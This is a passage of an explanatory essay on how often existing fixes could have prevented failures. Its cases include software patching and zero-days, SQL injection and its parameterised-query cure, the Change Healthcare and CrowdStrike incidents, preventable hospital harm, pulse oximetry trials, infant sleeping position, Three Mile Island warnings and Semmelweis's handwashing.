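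A fairer test was to run Aspirator on the latest versions of nine systems. It checked 36,745 handlers and found 121 bugs and 379 doubtful practices, but also raised 115 false alarms. A developer would have had an average of 68 warnings to read per system, and each scan took less than 15 seconds on a laptop. Most of these projects already used a checker with more than 400 rules, so their developers were not neglecting automated checks in general.

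Finding a bug prevents a failure only if somebody then fixes it. Yuan and colleagues reported 171 of the problems, and by publication developers had fixed 73, confirmed another 70 without fixing them and rejected 17. If developers had fixed only that proportion of the detectable faults, they would have prevented 25% of catastrophic failures rather than 58%. They may well have fixed more of the reported problems after publication.

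Some developers did not see the point, and one replied, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception". In an empty HBase handler, a developer had written that the error would never happen, but it could if a number grew too large for the space allotted to it. Deadlines mattered too. When the researchers ran Aspirator on its own code, they found five empty handlers they had added just to get the program to compile.

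A comparison between careful and careless projects would be better evidence that good error handling prevents disasters. Cassandra had the fewest bugs per handler and the fewest catastrophic failures, at 2 of its 40 sampled failures. But HBase had about a third as many bugs per handler as HDFS, and 51% of its sampled failures were catastrophic, compared with 22% for HDFS. Cassandra also has no master machine whose loss can stop the others, so its good record may be due more to its design than to its error handling.

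All this concerns code that is now more than a decade old. It is good evidence that elementary faults could survive in heavily used and tested software, but not of how common such faults are today.

### How much goes unpatched

The largest regular survey of break-ins is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which the American telecoms company compiles from the records of police forces, insurers and security firms. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from Verizon's reporting year of November 2024 to October 2025. Excluding breaches caused by employees' mistakes or misconduct, attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of the cases where the route was known, and with stolen passwords or similar credentials in 13%. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, found a similar share for software flaws, 32%, in its own cases (Kutscher, *M-Trends 2026*).

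Verizon also measured how well organisations patch the flaws on a public list, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), of those that attackers are known to have used. Organisations fully patched only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. The 26% comes from about 13,000 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

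The typical organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to patch, which could account for the whole decline without any increase in carelessness. A team that had patched 38 out of 100 flaws and then faced 150 would have patched 25% of them if it still patched 38, almost exactly the share Verizon found. This calculation is crude because it applies a typical organisation's workload to everyone.

Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, found the same pattern in more detailed data that the security company Qualys had supplied to Verizon. The analysis counted each flaw on each machine as a separate case. The number of cases rose by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Organisations patched 30% more cases before CISA had listed the flaw, but the share they patched that early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Some of the growth may reflect Qualys scanning more machines. Qualys also sells patching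 software, so Abbasi's conclusion that only automation can close the gap suits its business.

Abbasi's figures seem to contradict Verizon's on how quickly organisations fixed flaws. In Abbasi's data, organisations had dealt with 65% of the cases within 28 days of CISA's listing, and the median time from detection to repair was nine days, compared with Verizon's 43. The figures most likely differ because Verizon counted a flaw as fully patched only when an organisation had removed it everywhere. A company that patches 97 of 100 affected machines has closed 97% of its cases but has not fully patched the flaw.

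A small chance of missing each machine can add up to a large chance of missing at least one, and an attacker may need only one. About 9% of Abbasi's cases stayed open for the long term. If an organisation had a flaw on 14 machines, and each had an independent 9% chance of being missed, it would have only a 27% chance of patching them all. Many organisations in the unpatched 74% may therefore resemble Equifax, which generally patched its machines but missed one that mattered.

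### Attacks that come before the patch

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the first known attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the patch was released in 2018, one day before in 2024, and an estimated seven days before in 2025. If the typical victim were attacked before the patch came out, cutting Verizon's 43 days to zero would make little difference.

The average time from patch to first attack can be negative even if attackers first used most of the flaws after a patch was available, and even if most victims were attacked after that point. Suppose attackers first use three flaws 49 days before their patches appear, and seven other flaws 11 days after. The average is minus seven days, although the patch came first for seven of the ten. Flaws that attackers use before a patch exists are called zero-days, and a few that stay hidden for a long time can lower the average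 a lot.

The average can also wrongly suggest that most flaws had a patch before anyone exploited them. In 2023, the average first attack came five days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Yet attackers used 97 of that year's 138 exploited flaws, or 70%, as zero-days, before a patch was available. A minority of late first attacks kept the average after the patch date.

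The dates are also rough. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant: 70% of Exploited Vulnerabilities in 2023 Were Zero-Days* notes that victims and vendors often do not disclose when the first attack happened, or give only the month or quarter, so an average of minus seven days could easily be off by several days. Rough dates are less likely to explain the steady fall since 2018, though part of it could come from investigators getting better at spotting early attacks.

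Mandiant counts each flaw once, at its first attack, however many victims follow. The first flaw on its list of the most exploited in 2025 was in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software. At least four groups of attackers probably used it before SAP released a patch in April, and six more used it afterwards. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint before the July patches, and three more used it afterwards. Both flaws count as zero-days, but a company that patched at once would have been protected from the later groups.

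Counting groups does not show how many victims were attacked before a patch and how many after, because one group can rob hundreds of companies in a single campaign. That may have happened with Oracle's E-Business Suite, where thieves broke in as early as August 2025, weeks before a patch, and then sent extortion emails to many organisations. For the SAP and SharePoint flaws, it is unclear whether most victims were attacked before or after the patch.

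### How many victims could have patched?

None of these figures measures the share of victims who had a patch available when attackers broke in. The 70% from 2023 is a share of flaws, and the 26% is a share of patching jobs, mostly at organisations that suffered no breach, so the two can't be combined to get a share of victims.

Prompt patching could have closed the way in for at most 31% of the breaches Verizon could trace. If half the victims whose attackers came in through a flaw had a patch available, the share would be about 16%. If nine in ten had one, it would be 28%. The share of breaches prevented would be lower, because some attackers would have found another route.

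To find the real share, investigators would need to record three dates for each victim: when the vendor released the patch, when the attacker got in, and when the organisation could reasonably have installed the patch. The third date matters because a company attacked two hours after a patch's release had a known fix but almost no time to install it. Mandiant found that, for flaws disclosed in 2023 and first attacked after a patch was released, the first attack was most likely to come within a month of the patch. Whether a victim counts as having left a known fix unused could therefore often depend on how quickly organisations are expected to patch.

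### A cure for a whole class of flaw

A zero-day has no patch, but somebody may still have known how to avoid it. The clearest example is SQL injection, an attack on programs that store their data in a database. Such programs send the database instructions in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written one builds each instruction by pasting in whatever a user types. To look up a customer, it might send:

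```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Smith'
```

If a visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, the instruction becomes a request for every customer record where the name is x or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns the whole list. Other inputs can change or delete records.

The fix is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the instruction with a placeholder, `WHERE name = ?`, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the instruction before using the text, so it treats the text only as a name to search for, whatever characters it contains. This prevents the attack wherever programmers use it for the values in a query, but placeholders generally cannot stand for the name of a table or column.

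A hacker magazine described SQL injection in 1998, when databases already supported parameterised queries, a defence against it. Yet in May 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used a previously unknown SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a program for transferring files, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. The vendor, Progress Software, released a patch within days, but by then Cl0p had taken much of what it wanted.

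Whether a known fix existed in that case depends on whether an investigator looks at the customers or the vendor. MOVEit's customers had no patch and could not rewrite the product, so an investigator who looked only at them would record a zero-day with no fix. But Progress, the vendor, could have found the fix in any textbook on web programming, and it had been available for a quarter of a century.

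Flaws of this sort are still common. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. It reports that SQL injection and the closely related command injection were common in the web-facing equipment that companies buy, but gives no figure for either. About 35% of the 90 involved memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes parts of memory that it should not. Some programming languages prevent most such errors, but rewriting an operating system in one of them is a much bigger job than correcting a database query.

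The claim that most zero-days had a known fix becomes weaker as the fix becomes more general. A programmer told to use parameterised queries knows exactly what to change. The advice to check all input covers far more flaws, but a programmer can believe they have followed it and be wrong. If "write correct code" counted as a fix, every flaw would count as preventable. A fair count would include only fixes specific enough for an outsider to check, before any attack, whether a program had them.

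Some signs suggest that class-wide measures work. Browser makers added layers of protection over several years, and in 2025 browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days. Charrier and colleagues think the protections partly explain the low share, but they add that attackers have become better at hiding, so some attacks on browsers may have gone undetected.

### One login without a second check

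Patching does not stop an attacker who has a valid password. The standard fix is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone.

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, processes insurance claims and payments for much of the American health system. On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter a remote-access portal for staff that did not require multi-factor authentication. They moved through the network, copied data and, nine days later, encrypted the company's systems. Pharmacies and hospitals across the country could not process claims. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, and the breach exposed the records of about 190 million people.

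UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that company policy was to have multi-factor authentication on every system reachable from outside. He said UnitedHealth was still upgrading the older technology at Change, which it had bought in 2022. As at Equifax, managers had approved the safeguard, but it was missing from the system the attackers targeted.

Multi-factor authentication would very probably have stopped this login, because the criminals were relying on stolen credentials. It might not have stopped a determined group for good. Mandiant describes one gang that phones company help desks, impersonates employees and asks staff to reset both the password and the second factor.

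Missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication is widespread. Verizon looked at suppliers and other outside firms whose cloud accounts had this problem and found that only 23% of the firms fully corrected it, although half of the individual gaps were closed within a month. The same happens with patches, where organisations fix most cases and leave a few behind.

### When the fix does the damage

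Updates can cause harm, which makes faster patching harder to recommend. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. The update required Falcon to read 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

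CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. No attacker was involved, and the affected organisations had bought protection and kept it up to date.

Known fixes existed for this failure too. Software companies had long released updates to a small group of machines first to check for problems. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed rather than 8.5 million. The company did not stage this kind of update because it contained new attack patterns, not new program code, and customers wanted the patterns quickly. It also relied on an automatic check, which had a bug and passed the faulty file. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged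 releases and given customers more control over when updates arrive.

Holding an update back for a day to test it would add little to the median of 43 days that organisations already take to install one. The delay would matter much more to an organisation that installs patches within hours, particularly when attackers are already using the flaw. For that organisation, the right choice depends on whether an attack or a faulty update is more likely that day, and the answer will differ between a hospital's public website and the computers in its operating theatres.

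The pressure to patch quickly is likely to grow. Researchers and attackers are both using AI to find flaws, and Help Net Security expects this to increase the number that organisations have to patch. If security teams respond by testing each update less, more faulty updates will reach the machines they manage.

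## How often could existing methods have prevented harm to patients?

Medical researchers can avoid one weakness of accident investigations by randomly sampling everyone a hospital admits, including the majority who come to no harm. Their estimates of how much harm was preventable still range from a few percent to nearly all of it, partly because the doctors who judge the cases disagree.

*The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates, Levine and colleagues, 2023) examined a sample of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Nurses searched the records for possible adverse events. The study defined an adverse event, according to NEJM Journal Watch, as an unintended physical injury from medical care that required extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or that caused death. Doctors then decided whether each event had happened and whether it was preventable. They found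 at least one adverse event in 23.6% of admissions and judged 222 of the 978 events (22.7%) preventable.

Most of the preventable events were not serious. Twenty-nine admissions (1.0%) involved a serious preventable event, meaning one that led to substantial treatment, a prolonged recovery, or worse. Seven patients died, and the doctors considered one of those deaths preventable. Seven deaths are too few for a useful estimate of the preventable share, which could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%.

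"Preventable" here meant preventable given today's medical knowledge, according to PatientEngagementHIT's *Patient Safety Events Occur in a Quarter of Inpatient Hospitalizations*. This is a looser standard than having a known fix, because harm could count as preventable without anyone naming a measure the ward could have used in 2018. Bates did name some measures in *Adverse Event Rates Still High Among Hospitalized Patients*: software that helps doctors prescribe safely, beds designed to reduce falls and pressure ulcers, and sets of routine steps against infection. The 22.7% is the share preventable by all possible measures together, not by any one of them.

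### Doctors disagree about the same deaths

Every estimate of preventable harm to patients rests on doctors' opinions about what would have happened under better care. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients a year in the United States. In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a study of 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals. Several doctors had reviewed many of the same records. In almost every case where one doctor blamed an error for the death, most of the other reviewers disagreed, according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*.

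Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, including Hofer, measured the disagreement in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (2016). They reanalysed the 111 American deaths and added 191 from Britain. The reliability of a single review was 0.23 in the American sample and 0.27 in the British one, meaning that only about a quarter of the variation in ratings came from real differences between the deaths. The rest came from some doctors being stricter than others and from inconsistency between reviews.

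Averaging several reviews helps, but slowly. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If a single review has a reliability (r) of 0.25, two reviews together have a reliability of 0.4, and it takes 12 to reach 0.8, the level Manaseki-Holland and colleagues wanted for a decision about any one death. The study behind the Institute's figure of 98,000 used two reviews.

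When preventable deaths are rare, disagreement among reviewers makes the estimates too high as well as less precise, because deaths wrongly counted as preventable outnumber those missed. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 deaths were really preventable. A doctor who recognises eight of those, and wrongly blames poor care for 5% of the other 990, will report about 58 preventable deaths, nearly six times the true number.

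Something like this seems to have happened with the veterans. The doctors rated deaths "probably" or "definitely" preventable in 8.6% of reviews. After removing the inconsistency statistically, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimated that fewer than 1% of the deaths were more likely than not preventable.

Better care could still have saved more than 1% of the patients, despite that figure. On average, the American reviewers put the chance of preventing a death at 12.4%. If 100 patients each had a 12% chance of being saved, better care would save about 12 of them, even though each of them would probably die anyway. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues warn against using the ratings this way, because there is no evidence that a doctor's "12%" corresponds to a real probability of 12%. Their own figure has the same problem, because it depends on what doctors mean by "50%".

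A committee may also judge the same event differently on a second review. For *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018) had a Dutch hospital's review committee reassess the records of 50 patients who had died, without seeing its earlier verdicts. The committee was fairly consistent about whether an adverse event had occurred. But of the 23 events it assessed for preventability both times, it called 17 (74%) preventable in the first round and 11 (48%) in the second. The numbers are small, but the committee's definition probably contributed to the difference. It counted an event as preventable if, in retrospect, certain measures could have prevented it, whether or not anyone had known of those measures beforehand.

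Estimates of preventability also depend on who reviews the cases. One study described in *Preventability of Severe Maternal Morbidity*, a review of serious complications of pregnancy and childbirth, found that outside reviewers judged 55% of severe bleeding cases preventable, while the hospital's own staff judged 22% preventable. Staff may excuse their colleagues, or outsiders may not appreciate the conditions on the ward.

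Comparisons between studies mean little because the results depend so much on definitions and reviewers. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* (de Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues, 2008) found a median preventable share of 43.5% in eight studies, nearly twice the Massachusetts figure. In *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, a review of studies that used much the same search method as Bates and colleagues, the share ranged from 7% to 93%. The lower Massachusetts figure is therefore not proof that hospitals had become safer since 2008, although some hospitals are certainly safer than others.

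### Patients who had little time left

The reviewers rated 6% of the deaths probably or definitely preventable, but Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived at least three months in good health if their care had been optimal. Many of the others were so ill that they would soon have died of something else. The 0.5% is a statistical estimate rather than a count, since 0.5% of 111 patients is less than one person.

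Leape (2001) attacked the study in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, pointing out that 6% of 111 is only seven patients, all veterans and most of them elderly, and that many of the deaths had only one reviewer. Leape, a Harvard doctor, had helped write the Institute's report and so had a stake in the argument. He also suspected that the reviewers wanted to show that things were not as bad as people said. That suspicion seems less likely to be right, because the reviewers worked in the late 1990s, probably before the Institute's report made the numbers famous.

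A larger study, *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017), has since found a similar drop. It classed 8.4% of 480 deaths as possibly preventable, after allowing for errors in the reviewers' ratings. Reviewers thought that only about 1% of all the patients who died would have been alive three months later with perfect care.

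Leape also objected on ethical grounds that an error matters even if the patient was dying, and that the purpose of studying it is to protect the next patient, who may have decades to live. He is right if the question is whether a hospital neglected a known fix, because giving ten times the proper dose is the same mistake whether the patient is frail or healthy. But the months or years of life that each fix would add matter a great deal when a health service has to choose between fixes, and a total that ignores them will make some fixes look more valuable than they are.

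### Monitors in the operating theatre

Reviewers can more easily judge whether an injury was preventable when they only have to consider one kind of device. *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (Tinker and colleagues, 1989) covers 1,175 malpractice claims about anaesthesia, filed between 1974 and 1988. Anaesthetists judged that more monitoring equipment would have prevented the injury in 31.5% of the 1,097 cases with enough information.

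The reviewers thought that two monitors, the pulse oximeter and the capnometer, could together have prevented 93% of the preventable injuries, or about 29% of all the injuries they were able to judge. A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin, usually at a fingertip, to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. A capnometer measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, which can show that a breathing tube has gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe. The preventable injuries were also the worst ones, and the typical preventable case ended in death. *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (Caplan and colleagues, 1990) covered claims that involved breathing problems, and reviewers considered 72% of the outcomes preventable with better monitoring.

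However, Tinker and colleagues told the reviewers to count monitors that were available when the review took place, even if they had not been available when the injury happened. Some of the 31.5% therefore had no known fix at the time, and the abstract does not give the number. According to OpenAnesthesia, American guidance first recommended both monitors for every anaesthetic in 1986, after most of the period covered by the claims. The reviewers also knew how each case had ended and saw only patients who had made a claim.

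A randomised trial avoids these problems. In a Danish trial published in 1993, Moller and colleagues randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have an oximeter or not. Staff detected low oxygen in 7.9% of the patients with an oximeter and 0.4% of the others, and they gave the monitored patients more oxygen. Yet complications after surgery were no less common with an oximeter (10%) than without one (9.4%), and hospital death rates were 1.1% and 1.0%. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed this trial and four smaller ones and found no evidence that oximeters improved outcomes.

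The trial is good evidence against a large effect on ordinary complications, since it had an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 9.5% to 8%. It is weaker evidence against the reviewers' conclusion, because many ordinary complications, such as infected wounds, have little to do with oxygen during surgery, and the malpractice claims mostly concerned much rarer events. Only seven deaths in the trial were possibly due to the anaesthetic, three with the oximeter and four without.

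Four deaths among 10,490 unmonitored patients is a risk, p, of about 1 in 2,600. Suppose that oximeters reduce this risk by a fraction f. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold, each half of the trial needs roughly

7.85 × (2 − f) / (f²p) patients.

| True fall in anaesthetic deaths | Patients needed in total | Compared with the Danish trial |
|---|---|---|
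| 30% | 780,000 | 37 times as many |
| 50% | 250,000 | 12 times as many |
| 90% | 56,000 | Nearly 3 times as many |

The first row is close to what the reviewers' estimate implies. When hardly anyone uses a fix, the share of injuries it could have prevented equals its effectiveness, so a share of 31.5% would mean that monitors prevent a little under a third of such injuries. The table is rough because four deaths are too few to estimate the true risk well.

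The trial could hardly have shown whether oximeters prevent anaesthetic deaths, because so few patients died of the anaesthetic. Even if four unmonitored patients and no monitored ones had died of it, the result would not have been statistically significant, since a split that uneven happens by chance about one time in eight. The actual split of three to four is compatible with oximeters preventing almost 90% of anaesthetic deaths or more than quadrupling them. The trial alone cannot rule out such an increase, although a sensor clipped to a finger is very unlikely to cause one.

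Other results from the trial favour the oximeter but are not conclusive. Twelve monitored patients showed signs that the heart was short of oxygen, compared with 26 of the others. This difference was statistically significant, but the researchers compared many outcomes, so one such result could easily be due to chance. In a questionnaire, 18% of the anaesthetists said that an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event. They may have been right, but an anaesthetist who corrects a patient's low oxygen never finds out whether the patient would have recovered anyway.

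Better evidence is unlikely. The oximeter became part of the American standard in 1989, four years before the Danish results appeared, and Pedersen and colleagues note that many anaesthetists in rich countries would now refuse to work without one. The existing trials took place in Denmark and the United States, where well-trained anaesthetists might have noticed problems without the device, so oximeters could prevent more deaths in hospitals with fewer staff.

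### Babies put to sleep on their fronts

Sometimes the evidence for a fix exists but nobody has put it together. Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the unexplained death of a baby under a year old. Babies who sleep on their fronts are at much higher risk, but many childcare books recommended that position from the mid-1950s until 1988. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* switched its recommendation from the back to the front between its 1955 and 1956 editions. Spock later argued that a baby lying face up was more likely to choke on vomit and tended to develop a flattened head from always turning it the same way.

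Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, looked for the date at which research contradicted the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts. They added studies one at a time, in order of publication, to see when the combined result first became statistically significant. The comparison of front and back sleeping reached that point with the second study, published in 1970. The combined odds ratio was 2.93, which for a rare event means that babies sleeping on their fronts were about three times as likely to die as those on their backs. The uncertainty was large, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 7.47.

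Nobody combined the two studies at the time, and no further study of sleeping position appeared until 1986. Several researchers had collected data in the meantime but had not published them. National campaigns to put babies on their backs began around 1991, and SIDS then fell by 50–70% in many countries.

Gilbert and colleagues estimated how many deaths the delay caused in England and Wales by assuming that, without the bad advice, the SIDS rate would have been 0.6 per 1,000 births, as it was in the year after the British campaign. The actual rates from 1974 to 1991 imply about 11,000 extra deaths, or nearly 12 a week. Gilbert and colleagues also estimated at least 50,000 extra deaths in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia.

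This estimate assumes that sleeping position caused the whole difference. AAFP's *Clinical Evidence Handbook* notes that SIDS had begun to fall in some countries before their campaigns, so other changes may have helped. The preventable-share formula offers a rough check. In studies from before the advice changed, front sleeping roughly tripled the risk, which makes back sleeping about 66% effective. In later studies the risk was about seven times as high, which makes it 86% effective. If half of babies already slept on their backs and the other half on their fronts, the preventable share would be 49% using the earlier figure and 75% using the later one. The falls of 50–70% after the campaigns are about what we would expect if sleeping position caused most of the change.

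Gilbert and colleagues think the earlier and later studies differ because families at low risk were more likely to follow official advice, whatever it was. While doctors recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts, many low-risk families did so, which hid some of the harm. Once doctors recommended the back, the babies still sleeping on their fronts came more often from high-risk families, which made the position look even more dangerous than it was.

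It is less certain that a doctor in 1970 should have acted. Combining studies statistically was not yet normal practice in medicine, and the two available studies were weak. The first compared the position in which dead babies were found with the position in which living babies usually slept. The second found a significant result only for the usual position, and the study's author doubted that result. If researchers had compared front sleeping with all other positions, rather than only with back sleeping, the combined result would not have become significant until 1986.

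If advice had changed after 1986 instead of in the early 1970s, it would have prevented only about 3,000 of the 11,000 deaths, assuming they were spread evenly. The estimate of more than 10,000 lives therefore depends on treating the 1970 evidence as enough to change the advice. That evidence probably justified another study straight away, and Gilbert and colleagues argue that a review in the early 1970s should at least have prompted researchers to publish sooner.

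In 1944 Harold Abramson, a New York pathologist, reported that two-thirds of babies who had apparently suffocated were lying face down, and New York State began advising parents to avoid that position. The next year a paediatrician objected, citing experiments in which babies with blankets over their faces still got enough oxygen, and the campaign soon ended. By the definition used here, back sleeping was a known fix from the 1940s, but it was lost at the third stage in the table above because nobody had good evidence that it worked.

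### A cancer drug in the wrong syringe

Vincristine is a drug for leukaemia and other cancers. Doctors inject it into a vein, and it is nearly always fatal if injected into the fluid around the spinal cord. Many of these patients also need another drug, often methotrexate, injected into that fluid. If both drugs arrive in syringes, a doctor can pick up the wrong one. Wayne Jowett, an 18-year-old recovering from leukaemia, died in 2001 after doctors at the Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham made this mistake.

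Pharmacies can help prevent vincristine from being injected into the spine by mistake if they dilute it in a small infusion bag, known as a minibag. The bag connects to a drip and holds much more liquid than anyone would inject into a spine, so it makes the mistake difficult without relying on anyone to read a warning label. The World Health Organization recommended minibags in 2007, so they were certainly a known fix for any such death after that date. Some hospitals kept using syringes, partly because staff feared that the drug was more likely to leak from the vein and damage the surrounding tissue if given by slow drip. In 2016 a group of American cancer centres was still campaigning for hospitals to switch.

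No trial has shown that minibags save lives, and none is likely to, because injecting the drug into the spine by mistake is far rarer than a death under anaesthesia. The case for minibags rests on how the accident happens. An oximeter helps only if the patient's oxygen falls, the fall would have done harm, and the staff respond correctly. A minibag only has to make the drug hard to inject into the spine. Minibags would probably have prevented nearly all deaths from this mistake, a much higher share than oximeters could have prevented among deaths under anaesthesia. But the mistake kills so few patients that a hospital could switch to minibags and see no change in its overall rate of preventable harm.

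## Did the people in charge know about the fix?

When investigators write that an organisation "did not know" about a danger, they may mean any of four things. Nobody there may have heard of the hazard or the fix. An engineer may have known, but not the manager who could have acted. The manager may have heard the warning but thought it was wrong or applied to someone else's equipment. Or the organisation may once have known and then forgotten. What solves one of these problems may not solve another. For example, a second bulletin won't help a manager who read the first one and disagreed with it.

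| Condition | Who knew | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Nobody in the organisation | An outsider, such as a regulator, insurer or supplier, brings the knowledge in |
| Stuck knowledge | Someone, but not the person deciding | Warnings have a route to that person, who must answer them |
| Disbelief | The person deciding, who did not think it was true or relevant | Better evidence, or trying the measure before everyone agrees on the theory |
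| Forgetting | People who have since left or moved on | Engineers and managers build the lesson into equipment, rules and training |

Ignorance is probably most common in small organisations. The owners of T2 Laboratories, a small Florida chemical firm, apparently did not realise that their process could run out of control. Large organisations employ more specialists, so someone there usually knows something about the hazard or the fix, and the other three conditions matter more.

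### Three Mile Island and the memos

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the flow of water to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then it failed to close and cooling water escaped. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* an event that began almost exactly like the later accident at Three Mile Island.

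The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling circuit. A high level normally means that the circuit is full. But when a valve at the top of the tank sticks open, the pressure falls, water elsewhere in the circuit starts to boil, and the steam can push water up into the tank. The gauge then reads high while the reactor is running short of water. The Davis-Besse operators saw the level rise and cut back the emergency cooling. This did no serious harm because the reactor was at only 9% power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

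Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, investigated the event. On 1 November 1977 one of its engineers, Joseph Kelly, wrote to seven colleagues suggesting that the company give its customers clearer instructions on when to leave the emergency pumps running. One colleague replied that the operators had acted correctly, given their training. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who was in charge of analysing emergency cooling, warned in a blunter memo that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the same event would have uncovered the core.

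Dunn's proposed instructions then stalled in the department that dealt with customers. Its manager, Donald Hallman, worried that continuous pumping might overfill the system and damage it. In August 1978 Hallman asked another department for its opinion, and he still had no clear answer the following March.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that two people outside the company had also seen the danger. In January 1978 an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed the same problem and sent the results to the NRC and Babcock & Wilcox, which took nine months to reply. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC warned the companies that ran the reactors.

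On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took this to mean it was shut. They saw the pressurizer level rising and cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and severely damaged. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the water on.

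Other investigators had blamed the accident on operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have remained insignificant if the operators had left the cooling on, but did not consider their mistake the fundamental cause. The plant's emergency procedure did not explain that water would keep escaping until someone closed the backup valve.

These warnings are less likely than most to seem important only in hindsight, because they described something that had already happened. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and people in three organisations had reached much the same conclusion about what operators might do next. We don't know how many other worrying memos the company's engineers wrote in those years, or how many of them warned of problems that never happened.

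A warning would probably have saved the core, though this is also uncertain. The instruction would have been short (keep the water on while the pressure is low), and the operators would have had about a year to practise it. But more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the misleading light would still have been there.

Davis-Besse is also evidence against treating Three Mile Island as one of Perrow's normal accidents. Dunn had described the essentials of the sequence 13 months before the accident, though the operators may well have found it incomprehensible when it happened.

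The knowledge did not get from the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, to the plants. The American nuclear industry tried to close this gap after 1979 by exchanging reports of operating experience. Inside the company, Hallman had raised a reasonable technical question, but nobody had a deadline for answering it. Such a deadline might have helped, as might an interim warning to customers while the engineers argued, but more research into stuck valves would not have helped much.

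### Semmelweis and the doctors of Vienna

In the 1840s the General Hospital in Vienna had two maternity clinics, one staffed by doctors and medical students and the other by midwives. Many new mothers died of childbed fever, an infection that can spread from the womb into the blood, and far more of them died in the doctors' clinic. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician there, found the likely reason in March 1847, when his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. Kolletschka's body showed much the same damage as the mothers' bodies. The doctors and students regularly dissected corpses before examining patients, while the midwives did not, and Semmelweis concluded that the doctors and students were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands. From mid-May 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

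*Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* (Sinclair, 1909) gives the deaths for the last full year before handwashing began and the first full year with it.

| | Doctors' clinic | Midwives' clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1846, no chlorine washing | 459 of 4,010 women (11.4%) | 105 of 3,754 (2.8%) |
| 1848, washing in the doctors' clinic | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |

At the 1848 rate, about 51 women would have died in the doctors' clinic in 1846 instead of 459.

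Doctors elsewhere first saw much weaker figures than these, which look overwhelming now. In late 1847 Semmelweis's supporter Ferdinand von Hebra published the results of the first seven months of washing, when 3.0% of the women had died. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, explain why the figures were so weak. Several women had caught the fever that autumn after doctors examined a patient with an infected tumour and moved on to the next bed without washing. Semmelweis had not yet realised that living patients could also be a source of infection. The figures for early 1847 also contained an error, apparently 912 births in February instead of 312, which lowered the death rate before washing from 7.8% to 5.6%.

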